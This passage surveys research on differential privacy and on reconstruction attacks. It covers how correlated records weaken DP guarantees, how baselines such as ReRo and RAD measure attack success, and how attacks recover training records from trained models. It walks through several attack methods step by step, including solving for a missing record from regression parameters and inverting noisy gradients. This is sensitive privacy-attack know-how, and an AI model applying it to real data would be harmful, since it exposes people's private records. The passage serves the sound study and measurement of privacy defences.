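Researchers have disagreed about whether DP assumes independent records. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the dispute to a confusion between causation and association. DP limits how much changing Ines's row can change the output, whatever the other rows contain, but not how strongly the output is associated with her health, because her housemates' rows also carry information about it. In Frank McSherry's terms, DP protects "secrets from you" but not all "secrets about you". DP therefore limits what an attacker can infer only if the records are independent or the attacker already knows the other records.

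Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025) prove in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* that when records are correlated, an ε-DP mechanism can produce an output that leaks almost as much about a record as publishing the record itself, however small ε is. They measure leakage by how much an output can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing anything about a record. When records are independent, pure ε-DP is equivalent to keeping this factor at or below e^ε. Their proof for correlated records uses a table of yes-or-no answers in which, with some fixed probability, everyone else gives the same answer as the first person. The result still holds if that probability shrinks in proportion to a power of 1/n.

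Weaker correlations also let an attacker learn more. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016), in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, consider two numbers between 0 and 1, where the second is the average of the first and an unrelated random number. If a mechanism publishes their sum with enough noise for ε-DP, an attacker who knows this relationship can update their odds about the first number by a factor of up to e^(1.5ε) instead of e^ε.

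They also attacked real data from Gowalla, a social network where users shared their locations. Friends tended to visit places near each other. The attacks used noisy summaries of where users went. An attacker with partial knowledge of the data and the friendships learned more about a user's location than one who knew everyone else's locations but ignored the correlations between friends' locations.

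### Protecting related records

The simplest remedy is to make the whole group the privacy unit. The clinic could protect each household at ε = 1 by adding four times as much noise to its count, which would bring the attacker's success back to 70%. The multi-target theorem would apply again, with households as the targets, as long as the households were independent of each other.

This works less well for large groups. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) considers correlated measurements of one person taken at short intervals. Treating them as a single group requires noise roughly in proportion to the number of measurements, which makes the result useless.

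The Pufferfish privacy framework lets the developer account for partial correlations between records. The developer lists the secrets to protect, the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and the distributions that the data might plausibly come from. Under each distribution, the probability of any output may differ by at most a factor of e^ε between the two secrets in each pair, such as "Ines is infected" and "Ines is not infected". *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) explains that this requires less noise than treating the records as fully correlated.

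Liu and colleagues' dependent DP similarly adjusts the noise to the strength of the dependence. In their example of two numbers, dependent DP would require 1.5 times the usual noise, while treating the pair as one unit would require twice the usual noise.

These methods protect people only if the developer has described the correlations correctly. *Improving Utility for Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Correlated Columns using Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) warns that they can fail unexpectedly when the real correlations differ from the assumed ones. A model of the correlations estimated from the sensitive data can itself reveal patterns in the population and, particularly in small datasets, facts about individuals.

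## Should the measure be the attacker's success or the gain from a person's participation?

Suppose two attackers each guess the right diagnosis 55% of the time. The first started with ten equally likely codes and used the clinic's release to improve on a 10% chance of guessing right. The second knew that 55% of patients have code 2 and guessed 2 every time, without looking at the release. Reconstruction robustness (ReRo) limits how often an attacker succeeds, so both attackers get the same score. Many researchers would subtract the success rate the attacker could have achieved anyway, but there is more than one way to calculate it.

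*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) explains three ways to measure risk with a medical analogy. Absolute risk is like a patient's chance of dying within the next few months. A prior-to-posterior comparison compares that chance with what it was before a treatment. A counterfactual comparison is like a clinical trial, which compares patients who got the medicine with patients who got a placebo. In these terms, ReRo measures absolute risk, success minus baseline is a prior-to-posterior comparison, and reconstruction advantage (RAD) is a counterfactual one.

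### Success minus baseline

If s is the attacker's success rate and κ is the baseline, the additive advantage is s − κ. Kulynych and colleagues express risk this way and mention two normalised alternatives. One is (s − κ)/(1 − κ), the share of the gap between the baseline and certainty that the attack closes. The other is (1 − s)/(1 − κ), the share of the gap that remains, so the two add up to 1.

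With ten equally likely codes and randomised response at ε = 1, the attacker's success probability s is 0.232 and the baseline κ is 0.1. The additive advantage is therefore 0.132, which is 14.7% of the gap between the baseline and certain success.

Normalising matters most when a secret is rare. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, an attacker who guesses that nobody has it is right 99.99% of the time. An attacker who is always right would have an additive advantage of only 0.0001, but a normalised advantage of 1, the maximum.

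All three formulas use the best guess from the prior as their baseline. Like ReRo, they therefore fail to detect when a release informs the attacker without changing that guess. For example, under the skewed prior, where 55% of patients have code 2, the best attack on randomised response has an additive advantage of zero.

### The same attack with and without the record

RAD compares an attack with itself. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues define it as follows for an attack A that may use auxiliary information a(Z) about the target.

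1. Draw a target record Z and a stand-in Z′ independently from the prior.
2. Run the mechanism on the known records D₋ together with Z. Give the attacker the output and a(Z), and check whether the guess comes within η of Z.
3. Run the mechanism on D₋ together with Z′ instead. Give the attacker this output and the same a(Z), and check again whether the guess comes within η of Z.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

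As a formula,

RAD = Pr[ℓ(Z, A(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}), a(Z))) ≤ η] − Pr[ℓ(Z, A(M(D₋ ∪ {Z′}), a(Z))) ≤ η].

The auxiliary information can be nothing, the label of an image, every column except the diagnosis, or the entire record, so RAD extends Yeom and colleagues' main definition of advantage from a single attribute to any kind of reconstruction. In *Analysis and Measurement of Attack Resilience of Differential Privacy*, Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and Strufe (2024) called an earlier version unbiased reconstruction robustness. That version did not include auxiliary information.

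With randomised response and ten equally likely codes, an attacker who always guesses the reported code is right 23.2% of the time if the report is the patient's own and 10% if it came from a stand-in. RAD is therefore 0.132, the same as the additive advantage. Under the skewed prior, the two rates are 23.2% and 13.3%, so RAD is 0.099.

| Measure | Ten equally likely codes | 55% have code 2, 5% have each other code |
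| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest success rate | 0.232 | 0.55 |
| Baseline κ | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Highest additive advantage | 0.132 | 0 |
| Highest share of the gap closed | 0.147 | 0 |
| Highest RAD | 0.132 | 0.099 |

In the second column, RAD detects a leak that the other measures miss. But the attack with the highest RAD is right less than half as often as the attack that always guesses 2. A high RAD shows that the release depends on the person's record, but not that an attacker who wants to be right would use the attack.

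An attacker who already knows the entire record can still have a positive RAD. This attacker names the known record if the output looks as though the mechanism used it, and otherwise names a different one, which makes the attack a membership test. As Guerra-Balboa and colleagues note, RAD then equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, up to a constant factor that corrects for the chance that the stand-in is identical to the target.

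### How large RAD can be

Let c be the probability that two independent draws from the prior are the same record. It is 0.1 for ten equally likely codes and 0.325 for the skewed prior. Under the replace-one relation, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove that every attack satisfies

RAD ≤ TV · (1 − c),

where TV is the total variation distance, the most by which replacing one record can change the probability of any set of outputs.

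To see why, fix a target and a stand-in. If they are identical, the attack does equally well in both runs. If they differ, the two datasets are neighbours, so the probability of an output that leads the attacker to a correct guess differs by at most TV between the two runs. Since the target and stand-in differ with probability 1 − c, the average difference is at most TV · (1 − c). The argument works for any a(Z), so the bound holds however much the attacker knows about the target.

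A developer who knows only that a mechanism satisfies pure DP with ε = 1 must allow for a TV of up to 0.46. For ten equally likely codes, this limits RAD to 0.416. Randomised response with ten codes and the same ε has a TV of only 0.147, which limits RAD to 0.132. An attacker who guesses the reported code reaches this lower limit exactly.

A second bound uses the full description of the mechanism and of what the attacker knows. Write Pr[θ | z] for the probability of output θ when the target's record is z, and Pr[θ] for the average of this probability over the prior. Then

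RAD ≤ Σ_θ Σ_x max_ẑ Σ_z π_z (Pr[θ | z] − Pr[θ]).

The last sum runs over the records z that fit the auxiliary information x and lie within η of the guess ẑ. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. The attack that reaches this bound follows from the formula.

1. After seeing θ and x, list the records that fit x.
2. Give each one the weight π_z (Pr[θ | z] − Pr[θ]).
3. For each possible guess, add up the weights of the listed records within η of it.
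4. Make the guess with the highest total.

The best attack under ReRo uses the weight π_z Pr[θ | z], without subtracting Pr[θ]. If the report is 7 in the skewed example, code 2 has a weight of 0.047 under ReRo and code 7 has 0.012, so the attacker guesses 2. Under RAD, code 7 has a weight of 0.007 and code 2 has −0.004, so the attacker guesses 7. Code 2's weight is negative because a patient with code 2 is slightly less likely than average to produce a report of 7.

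This attack always reaches the second bound, so no tighter bound is possible for a given mechanism, prior and type of auxiliary information. The bound can also differ between mechanisms that have the same ε. For example, optimal unary encoding turns a code into a row of ten bits. It sends the true code's bit as 1 with probability ½ and each other bit as 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). With ten equally likely codes and ε = 5, its maximum RAD is 0.43, compared with 0.84 for randomised response. Even with an unlimited ε, its RAD cannot exceed 0.45, because the true code's bit is sent as 0 half the time.

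### The experiments in favour of RAD

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues first tested an attack that does not use the target model. They repeated Jayaraman and Evans's imputation attack, training a classifier on 49,000 other records and using it to guess the race or ethnicity of 1,000 targets. The classifier was right 81% of the time on Census19 and 73% on Texas-100X. They report these rates as the ReRo risk, whereas RAD was 0 on both datasets.

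The zeros follow from the definition. An attack that ignores the release makes the same guess whichever record the mechanism used, so the two success rates must be equal. The experiment does show how misleading a success rate can be without a baseline. Always guessing the most common race on Census19 is right about 78% of the time, and always guessing "not Hispanic" on Texas-100X is right about 72% of the time. Subtracting these baselines alone would have reduced the scores to about 0.03 and 0.01. The results are therefore a good argument against reporting only success, but a weak argument for choosing RAD over additive advantage.

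A second test varied the error threshold η for a mechanism that added Laplace noise to a sum of weekly working hours, where each person's hours ranged from 0 to 100. With η = 100, every guess counts as correct, so success is 100% for any ε. RAD rose as η increased to 40 and then fell, because beyond that point the attacker was increasingly likely to succeed without the person's record. κ also rises to 1 at η = 100, so the additive advantage would be zero there too.

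The third test used DP-SGD on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each attacker knew 999 of the 1,000 training images and had eight equally likely candidates for the last one, so κ was 0.125. Some attackers knew nothing else about the target, some knew which digit it showed, and some knew the entire image. Training took 100 steps, each on the full dataset. A reconstruction counted as a success only if it matched the target exactly.

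The attacker who knew nothing else had a success rate below the published ReRo bound of 1 − f(κ), but the other two exceeded the bound. The attacker who knew the entire image succeeded more than 60% of the time, even with ε at 4 or below. At ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the published bound with κ = 0.125 is about 41%. The RAD bounds held for all three attackers, and measured RAD came close to them.

### Do the reconstruction robustness bounds fail?

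Guerra-Balboa and colleagues describe these results as violations of the ReRo bounds. They acknowledge that the proofs assume an attacker with no specific knowledge about the target. An attacker who knows the digit no longer has eight equally likely candidates, so 0.125 is the wrong baseline.

Suppose the eight images show four different digits, two of each. An attacker who knows the digit can pick one of the two matching images at random and be right 50% of the time. This exceeds the published bound of 41%, although the attacker has learned nothing from the training run. If the developer first conditions the prior on the digit, κ becomes 0.5 and the bound rises to 82%. The best attack on two equally likely candidates succeeds at most 68% of the time at this noise level, so this bound holds.

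The same correction works for any auxiliary information. Once the attacker has learned x, the target is a draw from the prior conditioned on x, and the attack depends only on the release. The original theorem then applies with the conditional baseline κₓ. Averaging over x, and using the convexity of f as in the original proof, gives

success ≤ 1 − f(κ̄), where κ̄ = Σₓ Pr[x] κₓ.

Kulynych and colleagues already treat auxiliary information this way, and suggest modelling a journalist's baseline as a guess based on the target's demographics.

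If the attacker knows the entire record, only one candidate remains and κ is 1. The bound is then 1 − f(1) = 1, which is correct but useless, because the attacker can name the known record and succeed every time, however much noise the mechanism adds.

The experiments therefore don't refute the theorem, but they show how far off the bound can be when a developer calculates κ for a less knowledgeable attacker.

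The other part of the criticism still holds after the correction. As the attacker's prior knowledge grows, success approaches 1 even if the release adds nothing. ReRo can measure membership inference only by replacing the prior with a two-candidate one. RAD can use the original eight candidates, and at ε = 4 its bound for an attacker who knows the entire image is about 0.31, which is still informative.

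### What subtraction can hide

Subtracting a baseline hides how certain the attacker ends up. Suppose an insurer rejects anyone whose probability of having code 7 is above 90%. A release that raises Ines's probability from 85% to 95% and one that raises it from 5% to 15% both give an additive advantage of 0.1, but only the first leads the insurer to reject her.

RAD can be close to zero even when a release does serious harm. The large clinic's noisy count of older smokers with code 7 let an outsider guess Ines's code, but the guess would have worked almost as well if a stand-in record had replaced hers.

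The Census Bureau's adoption of DP set off a dispute among statisticians and economists about these measures. Jarmin and colleagues compared the three approaches against a list of requirements and concluded that none meets them all, though counterfactual comparisons meet the most and absolute risk the fewest. One requirement is that publishing something uninformative, such as a very noisy national population count, should count as almost no risk. Absolute risk fails this requirement whenever the attacker could already guess well.

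Another requirement is that learning about the population should not count as a breach of confidentiality. Jarmin and colleagues accept that such learning can harm people, but they would consider that harm separately, when deciding whether to publish the data. For example, if the main users of a dataset were foreign intelligence agencies trying to manipulate elections, the Bureau would probably withdraw it, even if nobody's record had leaked.

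Their critics consider absolute risk essential. Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) defend its use for public data releases in *The key role of absolute risk in the disclosure risk assessment*. Muralidhar, Ruggles and colleagues go further in *The counterfactual framework in Jarmin et al*, arguing that the counterfactual comparison does not measure respondents' disclosure risk at all.

The National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) does not recommend relying on relative or absolute risk alone. It treats relative risk as the part that a data publisher can control, while absolute risk is an intruder's chance of success after the release, such as one in 100 or one in a million. The report cites simulations by McClure and Reiter in which relative risk was low but absolute risk stayed high. They also found the reverse, where absolute risk was so low that a publisher could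 reasonably accept a larger relative increase.

There is a strong case for publishing both numbers, because neither can be calculated from the other. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data*, found that two synthetic datasets can be equally good for guessing facts about people outside the original data but differ eightfold in how much they memorise about people inside it. They present their comparison of the two groups as a complement to the success score. For an attack on Ines's diagnosis, a developer could report success, κ and RAD together. High success with a high κ would mean that the attacker already knew most of it. If κ and RAD were both low, high success would point to a population pattern that the release had made public.

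### How a baseline can make risk look small

Kulynych and colleagues warn that measures with an adjustable baseline could encourage "privacy theater". The bound on the attacker's success, 1 − f(κ), falls as the baseline κ falls, so a developer can make a release look safer by assuming that the attacker knows little.

If the developer reports additive advantage instead, a high κ can make the system look just as private, because an attacker who is already nearly always right has little to gain. Jarmin and colleagues describe how this could happen at a statistical agency. If the agency considers only an attacker like Amazon, which already has many people's names, addresses and purchases, publishing the same facts seems to add no risk, even though a neighbour who had none of them would learn a great deal.

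The US Census shows how much the choice of measure matters. Kulynych and colleagues calculated limits on how much the 2020 state-level data, which had an ε of 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, could raise an attacker's chance of success. The limit was 52 percentage points for the worst possible baseline, but less than 0.001 points for inferring whether a person has a disease that affects one in 10,000 people. The second limit looks reassuring mainly because the attacker is right 99.99% of the time before seeing any data.

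RAD has the same weakness. With this rare disease, two people drawn at random have the same status 99.98% of the time, so even an attack that exposed every patient would have a RAD of only 0.0002. Dividing by 1 − c removes this effect. When a developer doesn't know the prior, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues recommend assuming the worst one, which typically gives equal probability to the two records that are easiest to tell apart. They also suggest using TV as the limit, since it is valid for every prior.

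### Recognising a reconstruction without a prior

Sometimes nobody can calculate any of these baselines. A researcher who recovers a passage of text from a released model has only one model and one passage. They don't know the distribution the training data came from, and they can't retrain the model with a stand-in for the passage. Cohen and colleagues call this situation extraction and look for a way to tell whether the passage really came from the model.

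Under earlier definitions, a passage was extractable if some efficient program could produce it when given the model. Every passage meets this condition, because the program could contain the passage itself and ignore the model. Requiring the program to be shorter than the passage helps, but not enough, because a program that prints "34" a thousand times is much shorter than its output and still doesn't need the model.

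Cohen and colleagues therefore compare the attack with the shortest program that produces an acceptable match without the model. The length of that program is the Kolmogorov complexity, K. If the attack program has length L, the quality of the extraction is

1 − L/K.

Suppose a 100-character program retrieves a patient's medical note from a model, and the shortest program that could produce the note without the model has 2,000 characters. The quality is 0.95. If the shortest program without the model had 110 characters, the quality would be only 0.09. The programming language has to be a standard one such as Python, because otherwise somebody could invent a language in which a single command prints the note.

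K, like κ in the other measures, represents what an attacker could do without the release. It does not require a probability distribution, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Researchers can compress the passage with several programs and check that every result is much longer than the attack. This provides evidence but does not prove that K is large, because the programs could all miss a pattern that makes the text much easier to produce than it looks. For example, a pseudorandom generator can expand a short seed into a long text that appears incompressible.

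Cohen and colleagues doubt that a single definition can cover every case that people would recognise as reconstruction. They propose Narcissus resiliency as a condition that protects against reconstruction, and the complexity test as a sign that an attack has succeeded. Narcissus resiliency is closely related to RAD. If the attacker has no auxiliary information and only one record is unknown, Narcissus resiliency with ε = 0 means exactly that no attack has a RAD above δ.

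## How is reconstruction from a trained model tested?

Reconstruction robustness (ReRo) covers every possible attack, and researchers can't run them all. Instead, they run some attacks to estimate a lower bound on the highest achievable success rate, and they prove an upper bound mathematically. If an attack succeeds in 15% of 1,000 trials, the lower bound is 15%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points. If a proof shows that no attack can exceed 20%, the highest achievable rate is between about 15% and 20%. A wide gap may mean that the attack is weak, that the upper bound is loose, or both.

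### Solving for the missing record

For some models, such as linear and logistic regression, an informed adversary can calculate the missing record directly. Training these models is a convex problem with a single best solution, and Balle and colleagues based an attack on the fact that the gradients of all the training records sum to zero at that solution.

1. Calculate the gradient of every known record at the released parameters.
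2. Add them up. The target's gradient must be the negative of this sum.
3. Solve for the record that has this gradient.

Suppose the clinic fits a straight line that predicts blood pressure from age, and publishes the formula blood pressure = 80 + age. The attacker knows four of the five patients.

| Patient | Age | Blood pressure | Prediction | Prediction minus actual | Difference × age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
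| Omar | 34 | 115 | 114 | −1 | −34 |
| Petra | 52 | 133 | 132 | −1 | −52 |
| Lukas | 41 | 124 | 121 | −3 | −123 |
| Hana | 37 | 113 | 117 | 4 | 148 |
| Sum | | | | −1 | −61 |

For a least-squares line, each of the last two columns must sum to zero over all five patients. Ines's entries are therefore 1 and 61, so she is 61 years old. The line predicts 141 for her, which is 1 too high, so her blood pressure is 140.

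The attacker needs no prior knowledge about Ines, and the attack works whether or not the model overfits. However, training must have reached the exact optimum, and the attack fails if Ines's point lies exactly on the line, because both of her entries are then zero.

*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* extends the attack to a regression model released with normal noise. The attacker does the same calculation with the noisy parameters, which gives the approximate direction of the target record, and scales the result to a typical length. The attack doesn't determine the sign, so a reconstructed image may be the negative of the original. With suitable training settings, the squared error divided by the record's squared length is at most a constant times d/ρ, where d is the number of values in the record and ρ is the parameter of zero-concentrated differential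 privacy (DP).

The paper also proves a limit on every attack, under the replace-one relation. If the record's values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, this share is at least e^(−2ρ/d). This lower bound is 82% when ρ is a tenth of d and 14% when ρ equals d. Reconstruction therefore becomes possible at roughly the same point in the attack and in the proof. A typical private model is far below that point, since a ρ of about 1.05 is enough to guarantee ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

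### Training a network to reconstruct

Neural networks have many possible solutions, and developers rarely train them to an exact optimum. Balle and colleagues' attack on neural networks learns from examples how one record changes the trained model.

1. Take the known records, add one record from another source, and train a model just as the developer did. This is a shadow model.
2. Repeat with thousands of different added records.
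3. Train a second network, the reconstructor, to take a shadow model's parameters as input and produce the added record.
4. Give the reconstructor the released model's parameters.

They tested this in 2022 on small image classifiers. The one for CIFAR-10 had about 55,000 parameters and was only 40% accurate, and attacking it required a reconstructor with 226 million parameters. The table gives the average squared error per pixel over 1,000 targets. An attack counted as successful if its error was below the value in the first row, which is the distance from the target to the most similar image the attacker already had.

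| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most similar image already available | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack, using the model's parameters | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Using only the model's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Classifier uses ReLU, a common activation function | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Initialisation unknown | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

In the attack that used only outputs, the attacker ran a few hundred images through the model and recorded its raw scores for each label. On MNIST, this worked almost as well as having the parameters. On CIFAR-10, the error was four times larger but still below the threshold.

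The attacker doesn't need much data that resembles the target. On CIFAR-10, about 10,000 shadow models were enough to beat the threshold, and the added records could come from CIFAR-100, which contains different kinds of objects. The attack also worked when the training set contained 50,000 images besides the target.

The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the initialisation, the random parameters from which training starts. The same data can lead to very different parameters from different starting points, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one record. Balle and colleagues trained five million shadow models, with 500 starting points for each added record, but the error did not fall. Developers can't count on this protection, because an attacker can download the starting parameters of a model fine-tuned from a public one, and published training code sometimes contains a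 fixed random seed.

DP-SGD also defeated the attack, even with a large ε that barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. At strong privacy settings, the reconstructor still produced convincing handwritten digits, but they were the wrong ones, so a person who saw only the output could mistake the failure for a success.

### Inverting the gradients

The attack may have failed against DP-SGD because the model was safe or because the attack was poor. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues in 2023 let the attacker see every noisy gradient produced during training, since DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers them all.

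1. At each step t, subtract the clipped gradients of the known records. This leaves ḡₜ, which is the target's clipped gradient plus noise.
2. Take a trial image z and calculate gₜ(z), the clipped gradient it would have produced at that step.
3. Measure the mismatch over all steps, Σₜ (−⟨gₜ(z), ḡₜ⟩ + ‖gₜ(z) − ḡₜ‖₁).
4. Adjust the pixels of z to reduce the mismatch, and repeat.

The first term in the sum is an inner product, which rewards gradients that point the same way. The second adds up the absolute differences between their entries. Hayes and colleagues chose this formula after trying every alternative they found in earlier work on gradient inversion.

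At large ε, the attack's error was orders of magnitude lower than the reconstructor network's. Even so, the attack only began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The best proven lower bound available for comparison was a mean squared error of 1/(4(e^ε − 1)), which is less than 10⁻⁴⁴ at ε = 100. The bound therefore did not rule out near-perfect reconstruction at a noise level where the attack still failed.

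Attackers can sometimes see gradients in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model by sending updates to a server. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that gradient inversion doesn't apply when one organisation trains the model and the attacker sees only the result. The upper bounds for DP-SGD still hold in that case, but they may greatly overstate the risk.

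### Choosing from a list

Gradient inversion does not use the attacker's prior knowledge about the target. Hayes and colleagues' best attack starts from a list of candidates that includes the target.

1. Subtract the known records' gradients at each step, as before.
2. For each candidate, calculate the clipped gradient it would have produced at each step.
3. Take the inner product of this gradient with what remains of the noisy gradient, and add up the results over all steps.
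4. Choose the candidate with the highest total.

Suppose training takes 100 steps on the full dataset, with a clipping threshold of 1 and σ = 10. If every candidate's gradient is clipped to length 1, the true candidate's total grows by an average of 1 per step, to an average of 100. If the other candidates' gradients are at right angles to the target's, their totals average 0. The noise gives each total a standard deviation of 100, so with ten candidates whose gradients are all at right angles to one another, the true candidate has the highest total only about 34% of the time. The upper bound for this mechanism, 1 − f(κ) under the add-or-remove relation, is 39%.

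Hayes and colleagues found a similarly small gap in experiments. They fine-tuned the last layer of a large image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10, using the full dataset at every step. With ten candidates, the list attack came very close to the upper bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100. At ε = 10 the classifier's accuracy was 89%, compared with 94% without DP, so it was still accurate enough that someone might use it.

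On MNIST, the bound stayed fairly tight for ε below 10 and lists of up to 1,024 candidates, but the gap between the bound and the attack's success widened as ε or the number of candidates grew. The gap can also be wide on tables of personal data. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* reports an attack that correctly inferred the sex of respondents in a US survey dataset 65% of the time, against an upper bound of 84%.

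### How certain is the upper bound?

When batches are random, the upper bound comes from Hayes and colleagues' Monte Carlo simulation, so it has its own sampling error. With a million draws and ten candidates, the simulation keeps the 100,000 draws with the highest likelihood ratios.

The estimate has two sources of error. The 100,000 highest draws in a sample only approximate the top 10% of the distribution, but with 99.9% confidence the true share is within 0.2 percentage points of 10%. The final averaging step adds an error of less than 0.01. For the mechanism in the example above, the first error changes the bound by about 0.004, so the estimate should be within about 0.015 of the true value of 0.39.

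Kulynych and colleagues object that the simulation gives an estimate, not a proven bound. With unlimited samples, the estimate would converge to 1 − f(κ). Developers can calculate that value directly with privacy accounting software, so the simulation is now mainly useful as a check.

### The same ε can hide different risks

Random batches also make the attack harder, because most of the noisy gradients contain no information about the target. Hayes and colleagues adapted the list attack by keeping only the largest inner products for each candidate. If each batch includes 1% of the data and training takes 100 steps, the target appears in one batch on average, so the attack keeps only the largest inner product.

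They ran this attack, again with ten candidates, on the 100-step training runs mentioned earlier, which all had ε = 4 but different upper bounds.

| Share of the data used per step | Attack's success | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The attack on the second model succeeded more often than any attack on the first model could, so the difference in risk isn't due to a loose bound. If a developer reports only ε = 4, readers can't tell whether an attacker with ten candidates gains at most 10 percentage points over guessing or at least 22.

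The table also shows that the attack achieves nearly all of the gain that the bound allows at a sampling rate of 99%, but only about half at 1%, which is closer to how developers usually train. A better attack might therefore exist at the lower rate.

### Attackers who start from scratch

A list that contains the target gives the attacker a large advantage. In *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (2024), since revised as *From Mean to Extreme*, Ziller, Riess and colleagues argue that such a list makes the attack pointless, because the attacker already has the record. They instead consider an attacker who knows nothing about the data except its size, but can design the model. A dishonest server in federated learning could be in this position.

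The attack replaces the model with a weighted sum of the inputs and uses that sum as the training loss. The gradient with respect to the weights is then the training record. Without DP, the attacker recovers the record exactly. With DP-SGD, the attacker gets the clipped record plus noise, and can average the noisy copies if the record is used at more than one step.

The table compares this attacker with one who has ten candidates. Both target a record of 1,000 numbers, with σ = 1 and every record used at every step. The correlation is between the true record and the attacker's noisy copy, and 100% would mean a perfect match except for differences in brightness and contrast.

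| Training steps | Highest success rate with ten candidates | Highest average correlation from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38.9% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 10.0% |

After ten steps, the attacker with a list is almost certain to identify the record, while the attacker without one has a copy that is nearly all noise.

These figures describe one attack's raw output and don't limit what a more skilled attacker could do with it. For example, the formula gives an average squared error of at least 1 per pixel after one step with a clipping threshold of 1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can ignore the gradient, guess a plain mid-grey picture, and have an error of at most 0.25. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a good image generator could remove much of the noise. They expect the true risk to fall between their figures and the worst case, and recommend publishing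 both.

*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* cites a 2024 medical imaging study led by Ziller among the evidence that very large privacy budgets, which give only weak guarantees, can protect against reconstruction with almost no loss of accuracy.

### A minimum error for every attack

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* proves a minimum average error that applies to any attack, including one that uses an image generator. The attacker knows every other record and the distribution the data came from, and sees every noisy update. The proof combines two quantities. One is a limit on the number of bits, I, that training reveals about a record, which depends only on the sampling rates and the noise and not on the size of the model. The other is the entropy h, which measures how uncertain the record was beforehand and which a developer can estimate from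 sample data. If a record consists of m numbers, then apart from a small correction for rounding,

average squared error ≥ (m / 2πe) · 2^(2(h − I)/m).

Suppose the record has 100 independent, normally distributed values with equal variances, and training reveals at most 50 bits about it. The attacker's typical error is then at least 2^(−50/100), or 71%, of what it would have been without the model. Pixels in real images are not independent, so the paper splits the images into small blocks and averages the entropies.

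On MNIST, CIFAR-10, photographs of celebrities and a subset of ImageNet, the method guaranteed a minimum error even at ε above 10. The strongest attacks tested still had a higher error than this minimum. An average can also conceal serious leaks. If half of the records leaked perfectly and the other half not at all, a developer would see an error of 71%, because the average squared error would be halved. ReRo is more informative when an exact copy is the main harm.

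### Attackers who know none of the training records

Most real attackers know few or none of the training records. In *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten attacks under these conditions, with the goal of recovering the whole dataset. Most of the attacks pick a class, such as one person in a face-recognition model, and adjust an image until the model assigns it to that class with high confidence. The best ones search only among the outputs of an image generator trained on other faces, so the reconstructed image always looks like a face.

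None of the ten attacks reproduced a training set exactly. It was hard to judge how close they came because the standard scores were unreliable. One score compares the overall distribution of the reconstructions with that of the real images. For one of the best attacks, this score improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 faces, even though the reconstructions looked less like the actual photographs.

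Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images, to compare reconstructions. They trained six classifiers on sets of increasing size, all of which included the same 1,000 photographs. For each of these photographs, they showed GPT-4o one reconstruction from each classifier and asked five times which was most similar to the original. If the size of the training set made no difference, GPT-4o would choose each classifier's reconstruction for about 167 photographs.

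| Attack | Wins, 1,000 training images | Wins, 20,000 training images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revealer | 349 | 54 |
| KEDMI | 303 | 35 |
| PLGMI | 325 | 68 |
| PLGMI on a fine-tuned model | 484 | 20 |

Two other models, InternVL 2.5 and Claude 3.7, showed the same pattern when they judged the attack on the fine-tuned model.

Wen and colleagues relate this to memorisation, which they measure by how much more often a model labels an image correctly when that image was in its training data. This measure averaged 1.00 for the smallest training set and 0.30 for the largest, so the models that memorised most were generally the easiest to attack. But the larger sets also had more photographs per person. The attacks produce a typical face for each person, which will naturally be closer to that person's only photograph than to any one of twenty. The experiment can't fully separate this effect from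 memorisation.

The pattern was also uneven, with sets of 5,000 or 10,000 images often doing better than sets of 2,000. With Swin, a transformer closer to current image models, the 2,000-image set won 435 times and the 1,000-image set only 101. GPT-4o had to choose a winner even if none of the six images resembled the person, so a win doesn't mean anyone could recognise the face.

Fine-tuning made the attacks more effective. GPT-4o compared reconstructions of 1,000 training photographs from two models, one trained on them from scratch and the other pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on them. It chose the fine-tuned model's reconstruction for 989 of the photographs. Most developers now start from a pre-trained model, so tests on models trained from scratch probably understate the risk.

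A realistic face might come from the attack's generator and reveal nothing about the model's training data. Wen and colleagues tested this by training the generators on a different set of faces, and the results got only moderately worse. They also stamped a black square on some of the model's training images. Two of the attacks they checked clearly reproduced the square, which the attacks could only have learned from the model. However, a mark shared by many images is a property of the dataset, so this doesn't show that an attack can recover one person's photograph.

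### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Without a proof, a developer can't tell from a failed attack whether the model is safe. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) made simple changes to existing attacks on face-recognition models to adapt them to the model under attack. Measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, and it rose most for the defences with the strongest reported privacy.

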